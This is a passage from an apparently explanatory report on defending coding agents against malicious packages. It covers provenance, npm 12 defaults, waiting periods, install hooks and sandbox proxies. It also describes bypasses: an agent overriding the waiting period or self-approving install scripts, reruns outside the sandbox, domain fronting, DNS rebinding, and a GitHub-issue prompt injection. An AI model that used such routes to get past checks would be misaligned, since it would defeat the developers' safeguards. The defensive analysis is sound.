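GitHub has since closed much of the route the attacker took. In June, it stopped less trusted workflows from writing to the cache that release workflows read (GitHub, 2026). Its standard tool for fetching a project's code also now blocks outsiders' code in the riskiest situations unless a project opts out. TanStack stopped using the type of workflow that the attacker exploited and turned off its build caches, as Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks*. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* recommends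 that no project use this type of workflow, because it had already led to several severe compromises.

Linsley complained that trusted publishing has no review of individual releases, so any code in the workflow can publish once the maintainer has set it up. With staged publishing, an opt-in feature that npm introduced the same month, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Since September, the maintainer can approve it only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. Staged publishing would probably have stopped the TanStack packages, unless the maintainer had approved the 84 unexpected requests.

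### Clues that nobody checked

In another attack three weeks later, the attestations did contain a clue. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes how a worm got into more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages on June 1. The attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to create short-lived branches with a counterfeit release workflow. npm accepted the releases because the repository and the workflow's filename matched its settings. Those settings allowed any branch, so the protections on the main branch did not apply.

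The attestations recorded the name of the throwaway branch, so a check that accepts only releases from the main branch would have rejected these packages. According to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, the project could also have prevented the releases by filling in an optional field in npm's settings that many maintainers leave blank.

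Account takeovers like this one may become more common as projects delete their tokens, because an attacker who controls a maintainer's computer or GitHub account can still start a genuine release. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js maintainer, describes a campaign in which someone urged the maintainers of many heavily used packages to install fake "review software".

Malicious packages with valid attestations have continued to appear. The infected keyv release in early August had one. Later that month, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, covers another case from September. A valid attestation is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a package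 is safe.

### What provenance does stop

SLSA's defenders reply that the standard was never meant to show that code is harmless. Level 2 mainly protects against impostors. The attacker in Bagmar and Saraf's dependency confusion test could copy pytest's name and invent a version number, but couldn't have produced an attestation naming pytest's real repository.

This protection works only if someone knows which repository to expect. For pytest, a tool could keep a list of expected repositories or check whether the new version comes from the same repository as earlier ones. But a hallucinated package name has no genuine repository. An attacker who registers the name can build the package in their own public repository and get a valid attestation for it, so an agent that checks only whether the attestation is valid would not detect the mistake.

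SLSA's analysis recommends independent rebuilding for attacks like the one on TanStack. A rebuilder is an organization that takes a project's source code, builds the package on its own isolated machines and distributes the result. The malicious files at TanStack were in the cache, not in the main branch's source code, so a rebuilder would have produced clean packages. Users can install the rebuilt package or compare it with the original. Comparing them requires a reproducible build, which gives exactly the same output every time.

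Rebuilding a package from source doesn't help if the malware is in the source code, as it was with keyv. The SLSA standard has a separate set of levels for this problem, covering evidence about how each change entered the repository, including who made it and whether anyone reviewed it. A company could refuse packages whose changes weren't reviewed by a second person, but this would exclude many small packages, because a project with one maintainer has nobody else to review changes.

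The table shows how these checks apply to four attacks, assuming that somebody enforces each check and that the projects normally publish the evidence it needs.

| Check | LiteLLM: upload with a stolen token | TanStack: attacker's code in the release workflow | Red Hat: release from a throwaway branch | keyv: malware in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation names the expected repository and workflow file | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
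| Attestation also names the main branch | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it | Probably misses it |
| Independent rebuild | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the rebuilder uses the main branch | Misses it |
| Second person reviewed every source change | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it if the rule covers all branches | Stops it if the reviewer notices |

Doing all of this for every dependency is more work than most organizations could manage alone. SLSA therefore allows a trusted verifier to check the evidence once and publish a signed summary for others to use. Users would still rely on the verifier's judgment about what evidence is enough.

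### A repository name that changes hands

Checking that a package came from the expected repository is also weak if the check relies on the repository's name, because the name doesn't show who owns it. In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in how npm matched trusted publishers to repositories (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm compared only the owner and project name until a repository had published its first version of the package.

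If a maintainer set up trusted publishing and then renamed or deleted the repository before publishing that way, the old name could become available. Anyone who registered it and added a workflow file with the right filename could publish new versions of the package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package, and it worked. Such a release gets a valid attestation that names the attacker's repository. That repository has the name the maintainer gave npm, so a check for that name would pass.

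Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. That averages several hundred per package, so the well-known packages in this section's other attacks were not necessarily at risk. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

BoostSecurity notes that another researcher had disclosed the underlying problem, the risk of recycled names in GitHub's identity tokens, in February 2025. Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce a fix until October 2. A trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

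### Who checks the evidence?

npm and PyPI both accept packages without attestations, and use of them is uneven. Even projects that set up trusted publishing don't always use it. Each of the packages Bloom found had a configuration for a repository that had never published it.

By default, neither `npm install` nor `pip install` verifies a package's attestations or refuses a package that has none. npm has a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which checks the registry's signatures and any attestations. Like npm's vulnerability audit, it comes after installation, when a malicious install script may already have run. It also can't check whether a package came from the repository the user expects, and the TanStack packages would have passed its checks. Python users need a separate tool to verify attestations.

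Agents don't make up for this. The harnesses in Bagmar and Saraf's study had no automatic check of a package's source, and Shan's agents never verified a signature. Agents also install too many packages for people to realistically check by hand. Bloom estimates that they install nearly 350 a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies, as Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. Bloom based this figure on its own monitoring of dozens of organizations, and those organizations may not be typical.

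A more practical option is to have the package manager do the checking. pnpm (2025), an alternative to npm that uses the same registry, has an optional setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier versions had. It ranks trusted publishing highest, then other provenance, then no evidence. If a project has always used trusted publishing, the setting blocks a version that a thief uploads from a laptop with a stolen token. It would also block a version from a maintainer who followed the OpenJS Foundation's advice and went back to publishing by hand, unless the user made an exception.

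The setting would have let the TanStack packages through, because their evidence of origin was as strong as that of any earlier release. But it runs on every install, even when the agent doesn't check where a package came from.

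## Which installation rules block bad packages, and what do they cost?

pnpm's setting belongs to a group of rules that a package manager applies to every install, whether or not the agent has noticed anything wrong. Package managers added many such rules in 2026. Looking back over sixteen weeks of release news, Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, found new waiting periods in more tools than any other feature, while the main JavaScript tools had stopped running packages' install scripts by default.

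### Turning off install scripts

npm 12 came out on July 8, 2026, with three stricter defaults, which GitHub (2026) describes:

- npm skips the install scripts of dependencies unless the project has approved them.
- npm refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository instead of the registry.
- npm refuses dependencies that come from any other web address.

The block on scripts also covers automatic compilation. Packages with parts written in C or C++ often include a file named binding.gyp, and older versions of npm compiled them automatically, even if they declared no install script. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) describes malware that used a small binding.gyp file to run its code this way, which hid it from scanners that look only for declared scripts. Git dependencies could also run code when the user had turned scripts off, by including an npm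 settings file that replaced the Git program with another one.

The block on other web addresses would have stopped PhantomRaven, a campaign that began in August 2025. Its packages pulled in malicious code as a dependency from an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* counts 126 of these packages, with 86,434 downloads.

npm was late to block scripts. Robert checked the release dates in the registry and found that pnpm had done it eighteen months earlier, in January 2025.

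Few packages have install scripts, but some of those are widely used. Gooding lists the image library sharp, the password library bcrypt and the browser-testing tools Playwright and Cypress among the packages that need approval. If nobody has approved a script, npm skips it, prints a warning and reports a successful install. The program fails later, when it tries to load a part that the skipped script would have compiled or downloaded.

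A stricter setting makes npm stop with an error instead of skipping a script. The obvious fix for an agent that gets this error is to run `npm approve-scripts` itself. The command shows which packages have scripts and what command each script runs, but not which files the script reads or whether it uses the network. An agent whose task is to get the project working has good reason to approve the whole list, so the rule is much stronger if a person has to approve the scripts.

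npm stores the approvals in package.json, and GitHub advises projects to commit them. In the running example, the clone therefore arrives with approvals that its authors chose. The new default also applies only to dependencies, not to the project's own scripts. It protects a developer well when an honest project has a compromised dependency, and poorly when the project itself is malicious.

### Code that runs on import

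In July 2026, attackers compromised several packages of AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing message-based programming interfaces. The malware ran when a program imported one of the packages, so turning off install scripts didn't stop it, as Microsoft (2026) pointed out. Many projects had one of these packages only as a transitive dependency.

A month later, a group of nearly 800 malicious npm packages appeared, none with an install script. Their READMEs included instructions to load them with `require()`, JavaScript's import function, according to The Hacker News (2026). In the package that OpenSourceMalware analyzed, that call alone started the infection. The agent in the running example makes the same kind of call when it checks that the project works.

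OpenSourceMalware also criticizes npm 12 because a compromised library that a project already uses will run inside the application anyway. It expects some package authors to move their setup work to places npm can't control, such as a script piped from the web. If many did, developers would be running scripts with no recorded hash instead of scripts that have one.

Blocking install scripts is still worthwhile because it lets agents download a package without running it. Nesbitt recommends that agents first fetch and check packages, then run them in an isolated environment. If install scripts are allowed, untrusted code runs before the packages reach that environment.

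pip has no list of approved scripts, but the option `--only-binary :all:` makes it refuse source distributions and accept only wheels, so no package's build code runs during installation. The option is off by default. It would have blocked most of the malicious packages that Guo and colleagues found on PyPI in 2024, but attackers can publish wheels just as easily, and the malicious LiteLLM versions included one. It also blocks legitimate packages that offer only source code, or no wheel for the user's type of machine.

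### Installing only what the lockfile lists

`npm ci` does a frozen install, which never departs from the lockfile. pnpm 11 added a similar command, `pnpm ci`, which deletes the installed packages first. Nesbitt proposes that agents always use frozen installs when a lockfile exists. An agent that needs a new dependency would write the change to the lockfile and submit it for review instead of installing the package and continuing its work.

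Installing only from a reviewed lockfile keeps out every release published after the last reviewed change, including all the takeovers described earlier, as long as no update happened during the attack. It doesn't help if a bad version is already in the lockfile or if a new project doesn't have one yet. It also slows the agent, because work stops until somebody has looked at each new package, and one package can add dozens of lines to the lockfile for its transitive dependencies.

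### Waiting periods

A waiting period blocks package versions published less than a set time ago, so the package manager installs the newest version that is old enough. The defaults differ widely.

| Tool | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age` | Off |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | One day, introduced in version 11 (April 2026) |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | Off |
| uv, a faster alternative to pip | `exclude-newer` | Off |
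| Dependabot, GitHub's update bot | `cooldown` | Three days, introduced in July 2026 |

Most developers therefore have no waiting period unless they set one. An old version of a package manager may ignore the setting without warning. Nesbitt mentions that an outdated pnpm did this in a later compromise of an Nx tool.

If users wait *w* hours before installing a new release, and the registry removes a malicious version *d* hours after it is published, users can install that version only between hour *w* and hour *d*. Their exposure lasts *d* − *w* hours, or zero if *w* is at least *d*.

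The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for just over two and a half hours. A wait of one day, or even three hours, would have reduced that exposure to zero. A two-hour wait, which VS Code applies to automatic extension updates, would have left about half an hour of exposure.

The packages of MALFEX, a campaign apparently run by one attacker, give the opposite result. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) reports that the attacker had published packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. Those eight infect Windows machines with programs that steal data or give the attacker remote control. One of them, function-flag, accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. It appeared in July 2024 and was last updated on August 4, 2025, and npm still offered it when the report came out on October 7, 2026.

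For that newest version, *d* is at least 429 days, and a seven-day wait leaves at least 422 of them. MALFEX is an extreme case, but heise online's *Infostealer for Windows, macOS and Linux found in ten packages on npm* describes other packages that stayed up from early July to late October 2025.

| Malicious release | Time online | Exposure with a one-day wait | Exposure with a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
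| keyv 6.0.0 | About 1 hour 40 minutes | None | None |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About 2 hours 30 minutes | None | None |
| The ten packages heise online describes | Nearly 4 months | Nearly 4 months | Over 3 months |
| Newest version of function-flag | At least 429 days | At least 428 days | At least 422 days |

Popularity probably explains the difference. When attackers take over a package that thousands of machines install every hour, someone soon notices, but hardly anybody looks at an obscure package published under its own name. A waiting period therefore protects well against takeovers but poorly against packages that were malicious from the start. These include packages with hallucinated names, because an attacker can register such a name, wait a week and then get the installs.

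Blocking install scripts and imposing a waiting period on new releases complement each other. function-flag starts its attack from a postinstall script, so npm 12 blocks the attack by default, however old the package is. LiteLLM's malware didn't need an install script, but a waiting period would have kept it out.

### How long should the wait be?

The usual advice is a waiting period of seven days, mostly because of an analysis by William Woodruff. In eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he examined, the malicious version was available for less than a week (recounted in Nesbitt, 2026). pnpm's developers chose a shorter default, explaining when they introduced the setting that registries remove most malicious versions within an hour.

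Ten prominent attacks are a small sample, and attacks become prominent partly because someone catches them. According to the announcement of an October conference talk listed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), nobody had yet done an evidence-based analysis of how long the wait should be. The speakers set out to provide one by measuring detection times in GitHub's security advisory database.

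Even that data will make waiting look somewhat better than it is, because a database contains only malware that somebody has found and recorded. Some of the MALFEX packages had no advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026).

### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A common objection is that waiting to install new versions only works because other people install them sooner. If everybody waited a week, a malicious version would sit unused for a week and then infect everyone at once.

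Malware can be found before it has any victims, because security companies download and scan new packages as soon as they appear. Researchers at one such company found the September Shai-Hulud payload that npm's own scanning had missed. Maintainers can also spot a release they didn't make, and a wait before installation gives them time to withdraw it. *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* attributes the benefit to people who report, assess and remove malware, and says they deal with the vast majority of it within hours of upload.

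The objection is partly right, though. The first person to report the LiteLLM attack was a victim whose machine had crashed. If nobody had installed those versions, detection would have depended on scanners and on LiteLLM's maintainers, and might have taken longer than two and a half hours. A seven-day wait would still have blocked the attack unless detection had taken more than a week. Attackers may also learn to write malware that stays inactive for the first week or hides from scanners, which would make waiting less effective.

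The setting that delays installing new releases is off by default in npm and pip, so universal waiting is a long way off. Willison calls waiting "our best defense right now" but acknowledges that it relies on someone else spotting the attack.

### What a waiting period breaks

A waiting period mostly blocks harmless releases. Jurković (2026) describes one in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*. He put a server between his company and the public registries to refuse any release less than seven days old. In the first twelve days it refused 71 downloads, about six a day, and all the ones he checked were normal releases of common web-development tools.

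When a minimum-age rule blocks a package, the error message may not mention the rule. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a help page from a company that sells package mirrors, warns that npm may report only a general failure. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, uv reports only that no compatible version exists when the only suitable one is too new. An agent that reads such a message may try another package or conclude that the name is wrong. If it works out the cause, it can run `npm install --min-release-age=0`, which overrides the project's setting for that command.

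Tools with different waiting periods can also conflict. An update bot may propose a version on the day of its release, and if a developer accepts it, npm won't install the version in the lockfile until its own waiting period ends. Classmethod's *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age* recommends giving the bot a similar waiting period.

Package managers differ in whether they apply the wait to versions already in a lockfile. Bundler, Ruby's package manager, lets those versions through so that existing projects keep working. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm has checked them before downloading anything. pnpm's stricter rule suits an agent that works on cloned projects, because otherwise a stranger could bypass the wait by putting an hour-old version in the lockfile.

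Finally, a waiting period needs a publication date that the publisher can't falsify. Composer, the package manager for PHP, gained a waiting period only in October 2026. Shocm (2026) explains in *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* that the date in Composer's package data came from the publisher, so an attacker could have backdated a malicious release. Some registries, including PyTorch's separate registry, provide no date, so uv's waiting period excluded all of PyTorch's files. A developer, gsprochette, fixed this in one project by applying the waiting period only to PyPI, which leaves packages from PyTorch's registry without one.

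### The opposite rule: always the newest release

Waiting to install new releases also delays any vulnerability fixes they contain. To avoid this delay, Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that makes a coding agent use the newest release of every dependency.

YUL runs as a hook in the harness. When the agent is about to write a manifest or run an install command with a fixed version, YUL looks up each dependency in its registry. If the agent has chosen an outdated version or a nonexistent package, YUL blocks the action and tells the agent what to change, and the agent tries again.

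Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs (29 percent), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39 percent). With YUL, 39 of the 42 outdated Opus runs and 52 of the 54 outdated DeepSeek runs ended on the newest release. Some failures were reasonable choices, such as the last version to support the project's programming tools. Others came from distrust of YUL's message. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek treated the message as a possible prompt injection because it named versions newer than any in the model's training data.

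The overall percentages depend heavily on GitHub Actions. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek. Both models had a rate of zero for npm and PyPI, the two registries that matter most here. Agents already do what YUL requires on those registries, so the protection still missing is a waiting period.

The two rules conflict. Sharma and colleagues note that waiting periods lengthen the time a project spends on outdated versions, while YUL treats the newest stable release in the registry as the right one. During the LiteLLM attack, YUL would have instructed an agent that had pinned the last clean version to replace it with the malicious one.

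Combining YUL with a package manager's waiting period can prevent an agent from installing any pinned version of a library. If version 3.0.6 came out yesterday, YUL rejects a pin on 3.0.5, and a package manager with a seven-day wait rejects 3.0.6. A range such as "3.0 or later" avoids this, because YUL accepts any range that includes the newest release, and the package manager then picks the newest version that is at least seven days old.

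### An exception for security fixes

A better solution is to wait by default and skip the wait only when the version in use has a known vulnerability. Several tools already do this:

- Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and tells pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, to ignore their own waits for that update.
- Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if the locked version has a security advisory or its maintainers have withdrawn it.
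- pnpm's `audit --fix` command adds the first repaired version to the list of exceptions, as Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, explains.

YUL could follow the same rule by requesting the newest release that has passed the waiting period, or the fixed version immediately if an advisory exists.

The exception should depend on the advisory, not on the release's own description. Otherwise an attacker could label a malicious version "urgent security fix", and an agent that read the release notes might let it in. The exception should also cover one version rather than the whole package. pnpm lets users exempt a package by name, but then every later release skips the wait, including any published by an attacker who has taken over the package.

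A waiting period still delays fixes that have no advisory, and attackers can use that time to find the flaw by studying the published fix. For most projects, this delay is probably less dangerous than installing every release on its first day, because a flaw does no harm until someone exploits it.

### One approved registry

The rules so far apply to packages from any registry. A company can instead direct every install to a package mirror, an internal server that stores copies of packages or relays requests for them, so machines don't need to contact public registries.

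Installing packages only through a company mirror removes the choice between registries that makes dependency confusion possible. The company still has to configure the mirror so that it never fetches packages with the company's private names from a public registry. If the mirror picks the higher version from a private and a public source, dependency confusion can still happen.

Dependency confusion attacks continue. Microsoft (2026) traced a campaign from May 2026 to one operator with three npm accounts. The packages collected information about the machines they reached, and the operator's server could later switch them to a full attack.

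It also helps to enforce the other rules on a mirror, because an agent can override npm's waiting period with one option but can't change a rule on a server it doesn't control. The community Ruby server gem.coop offers a simple version, an address that holds back every new package for 48 hours. Anyone can use the delay by installing from that address, without changing their tools.

npm can still fetch packages from places other than the mirror. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes four options that close these routes, one each for Git repositories, web addresses, local files and local folders. npm 12 turns off the first two sources by default and leaves local files and folders on. pip needs a different kind of restriction, because a line in requirements.txt can add another registry. The mirror is then only one source among several unless the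 network blocks the rest.

### Who approves the packages?

A mirror that relays everything on PyPI or npm removes dependency confusion but lets other malicious packages through. A stricter mirror serves only packages on an allowlist, but someone has to decide which packages to allow.

The agent shouldn't decide whether a package is allowed, because it may be acting on the README that recommended the bad package. A developer who wants the task finished is a better judge but has a reason to approve the package quickly. A separate security team is more independent, though it may know little about the package and can become a bottleneck. Bloom estimates that agents install hundreds of packages a month on a typical machine, so nobody can study each one, let alone every new version.

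One workable arrangement automates routine decisions and leaves unusual ones to people. Nesbitt suggests a list of vetted packages for agents, human review of new dependencies and automatic rejection of packages below a certain age or popularity. In the running example, the mirror would supply the project's well-known dependencies at once and hold back a package nobody at the company had used before. The developer would wait for that one, perhaps until the next day.

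Approving a package by name doesn't make its later versions safe. LiteLLM would have been on many companies' approved lists, and a mirror without a waiting period would have passed on the malicious versions. A mirror that stores copies can also prolong an attack by serving a bad version after the public registry has removed it, so someone has to watch for removals and delete the copies.

### A check before each install

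Companies that don't run a mirror can put a check into the harness. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code, a hook of about 400 lines that examines each `pip install` command before the shell runs it. It makes seven checks and blocks the command if any of them finds a problem:

- whether the name closely resembles that of a well-known package
- whether the package exists
- how old it is
- whether the command uses an unknown registry
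- whether a requirements file adds one
- whether a settings file redirects pip
- whether the version has a known vulnerability

The hook blocked ten of the eleven attacks it was tested on. It missed the error message that recommended an unneeded package. That package was real and had no flaw that a fixed rule could detect, but every model had refused it because the source of the advice was visible to them. The hook also blocked the vulnerable versions that every model had installed. Together, the hook and a good model stopped all eleven attacks.

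The hook raised few false alarms when Bagmar and Saraf ran the name and registry checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. It flagged five, all real packages whose names differ by one character from another package's, such as tomli and toml. A company could exempt them once. The test is weaker evidence about obscure packages, or about how often the age and vulnerability checks would interrupt normal work.

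Ten out of eleven is still weak evidence that the hook would stop a new attack. Bagmar and Saraf knew the eleven attacks when they wrote the checks, and several checks each target a single attack. For instance, one looks for a changed pip settings file because one of the scenarios changes that file. The result confirms that the checks work as intended but doesn't measure how many other attacks they would miss. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that they measured "construction rather than generalization". A fairer test would use attacks designed by other people, including some who had read the hook's code and were trying to evade it.

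Some gaps are clear even without such a test. Many hallucinated names don't resemble any real package's name, so comparing them with well-known names would not flag them. The hook would block an unregistered name, and it would block a newly registered package until it reached the minimum age. After that, an attacker's package could pass all seven checks.

The hook also reads only the command line, so it misses installs that don't name a package there, such as `uv sync`, which installs whatever the project's files list. YUL covers part of this gap by checking the manifest as well, and it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. When Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, the agent obeyed and YUL blocked the change.

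## How do limits on outbound traffic work?

Limits on outbound traffic restrict where harmful code can send data if it gets past the installation rules. Coding tools usually enforce these limits with a proxy, a program that makes network connections on behalf of other programs, and an allowlist of the hosts the proxy may contact.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent in the running example runs `npm install` inside Claude Code's sandbox on the developer's laptop. A compromised dependency has an install script that the project's authors approved. The script reads the GitHub token and the cloud key from its environment variables and tries to send them to `npm-cache.com`, the address ChainDrop used.

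1. The script has no direct route to the internet. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, the only way out of the sandbox is a Unix socket, a connection point between programs on the same machine. It leads to a proxy running outside the sandbox.
2. The script asks the proxy for a connection to `npm-cache.com`. The proxy can read this hostname because encryption starts only after the connection opens.
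3. The proxy looks for the hostname on its allowlist.
4. If the host is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted data back and forth. `npm-cache.com` isn't on the list, so the proxy holds the request and asks the developer whether to allow it. If the developer says no, the secrets stay in the sandbox.

npm's own request for `registry.npmjs.org` goes through the same steps and succeeds if the developer has approved that host.

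The last step depends on the developer's judgment. A request to allow `npm-cache.com` during an npm install looks reasonable, as would one for `models.litellm.cloud`, the address used in the LiteLLM attack. Companies can avoid mistaken approvals with a managed setting that blocks unlisted domains without asking.

The proxy has to run outside the sandbox so that the install script can't stop it or edit its list. The sandbox also has to limit file access, because malware could otherwise plant code that later runs outside the sandbox with normal network access.

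Programs usually find the proxy through a setting such as the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable. Malware that ignores this setting can't connect to the outside, because the proxy is the only route out. Legitimate programs that handle proxies badly also fail. Anthropic's *cloud environments* says Bun has known problems fetching packages through the proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

A proxy may also check the IP address behind a hostname, because an attacker can make a hostname point to a private address, such as a server on the company's internal network. Codex's optional local proxy blocks such hostnames even if they are on the allowlist. But an attacker who controls the hostname's records can return a public address for the check and a private one for the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the check reduces this risk but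 does not eliminate it.

### What the proxy can read

Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the website. A proxy can leave that encryption intact or break it open.

| Part of the request | Encryption intact | Proxy decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname, such as `github.com` | Visible | Visible |
| Path, such as which repository | Hidden | Visible |
| Method, such as fetching or uploading | Hidden | Visible |
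| Content | Hidden | Visible |
| Amount of data and timing | Visible | Visible |

Claude Code's local proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can only allow or block whole hosts. It also relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that this makes domain fronting possible, in which a program gives the proxy an approved hostname and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different site on the same provider's servers.

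A proxy that decrypts traffic sets up two encrypted connections, one with the program and one with the website, and can read everything that passes between them. It has to pose as the website, so it creates a certificate for each site and signs it with its own certificate authority, which the programs in the sandbox must trust.

This makes more precise rules possible. For example, GitHub lets an organization allow `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` without allowing other projects on the same server. A proxy that can read and change requests can also add credentials, so the program never has to hold them.

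Limits on outbound traffic can also depend on a web request's method, which specifies the type of action requested. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cloud can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading data. In OpenAI's example of an attack, a GitHub issue contains an instruction to run a script that sends the latest commit to an outside server with a POST request. The restriction would block that request.

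An agent limited to read-only HTTP methods such as GET can still leak data, because a program can put a stolen token in the address it requests. The restriction is therefore much weaker if the agent can contact any host. It helps mainly on approved hosts, where it prevents ordinary uploads such as publishing a package to npm. It can also break legitimate work, such as cloning a Git repository over HTTPS, which normally uses POST.

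Decryption has costs as well:

- **Privacy.** Whoever runs the proxy can read source code, messages to the model and passwords. If the proxy keeps detailed logs, those need protection too.
- **Breakage.** Some programs accept only one particular certificate for a site and reject the proxy's. Docker's *Network policies*, which describes an early version of its sandboxes for agents, recommends letting such traffic through without decryption. The proxy can then check only the host and port.
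- **A new secret.** Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust it. Installing the certificate only inside the sandbox, as Anthropic advises, keeps the rest of the laptop out of reach.

A proxy that decrypts traffic may still not search it for secrets. Docker's early version decrypted traffic by default but filtered only by host. A search for known tokens would also have missed the data stolen by the malware in LiteLLM and by ChainDrop, because both encrypted it before sending it. Enforcing rules about URL paths and HTTP methods is a stronger reason to decrypt.

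### The vendors' current settings

The table compares the default limits in several products. For Docker, which asks the user to choose a preset, it shows the middle one.

| Product | Network for the agent's commands | Network during setup | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Off | Unrestricted | Setup scripts |
| Codex on a laptop | Off, unless the user approves a request | No separate phase | The web search tool |
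| Claude Code on a laptop, with the sandbox on | Approved hosts, with a prompt for new ones | No separate phase | The agent's file tools and hooks |
| Claude Code cloud | Default allowlist | Same allowlist | GitHub operations and connectors to outside tools |
| Copilot cloud agent | Recommended allowlist | Not covered | Setup steps and MCP servers |
| Docker sandbox, "Balanced" preset | Baseline allowlist | Same allowlist if setup runs inside | Programs outside the sandbox |

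In GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, the firewall covers processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, but not MCP servers or configured setup steps. It therefore applies to a malicious package's install scripts if the agent runs `npm install` through Bash, but not if the same command is in the setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall, and advises against treating it as a complete security solution.

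Docker puts the whole agent inside a small virtual machine, so the limit on outbound traffic also covers tools that run there. The early version of the sandbox blocked all outside traffic except web requests. The agent must be able to reach its model, so the allowlist has to include the AI company's servers. According to Docker's *Local policy*, the Balanced preset allows these servers along with package managers, code hosts and common cloud services.

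The ready-made lists are long because the vendors don't know which tools a project uses. Codex cloud's "Common dependencies" list has about 70 domains, including google.com and microsoft.com. The project in the running example might need only GitHub and the npm registry. Data could leave through any of the extra hosts, especially those where anyone can upload. Codex also lets the developer start from an empty list, which takes some trial and error but allows far fewer destinations.

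The same allowlist entry can mean different things in different products. In Copilot's firewall, `example.com` also allows every subdomain, such as `files.example.com`. In Codex's local proxy and Docker's early version, it allows only that exact host. A developer who copies a list from one product to another may therefore allow more or fewer hosts than intended.

Some settings can remove the limit altogether. If the developer turns on network access for Codex's local commands but not the separate proxy feature, those commands can contact any host. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the developer has set it to stop instead.

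When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may also ask the developer for permission to rerun it outside. For example, `npm install` may fail because a dependency's install script needs to download a file from an unlisted host. If the developer approves the rerun, every install script in the project runs without the sandbox's network limit, including any malicious ones. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting can disable this option.

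A blocked connection can also reveal an attack. Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Docker's early version kept a log of allowed and blocked hosts. A developer who heard about ChainDrop could search either record for `npm-cache.com`. A blocked attempt would mean the malware had run, even though that connection failed.

### Installing packages before the network closes

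In Codex cloud, setup scripts install the project's packages with full internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. Vercel similarly suggests starting a sandbox with internet access, fetching the necessary data, then closing the network before running untrusted code.

But installing packages often means running untrusted code. In Codex cloud, an install script that runs during setup can contact any server. Nearly all the malicious packages that Guo and colleagues caught acted at installation, so data theft would often happen before the offline phase begins.

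An install script can steal only the secrets that are present when it runs. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex removes values stored as secrets before the agent starts but keeps environment variables for the whole task. Claude Code's cloud sessions handle both differently from Codex.

| | Codex cloud: setup | Codex cloud: agent | Claude Code cloud: setup | Claude Code cloud: agent |
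|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default network | Unrestricted | Off | Allowlist | Same allowlist |
| Stored secrets | Readable | Removed | Unavailable | Added by a proxy outside the machine |
| Environment variables | Readable | Readable | Not yet set | Readable |

In Codex cloud, secrets are readable only during setup, when the network is open. This protects them from the agent and from code that runs later, but not from install scripts. If the developer saved the cloud key as a Codex secret, a malicious install script could read it and send it anywhere. Storing a secret this way makes sense if the installation needs it, as with a token for a private registry. Nothing in setup needs the cloud key in the running example, so it would be safer outside the environment.

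Claude Code's cloud design protects setup better, because the setup script runs without the environment's secrets or variables and the allowlist already applies. Its disadvantage is that the agent keeps the same network access after setup. Anthropic tells users to put any value the setup script needs into the script itself. This would be a poor choice for a private registry's token, because anyone who uses the environment can read the script, and an install script that it starts might read it too.

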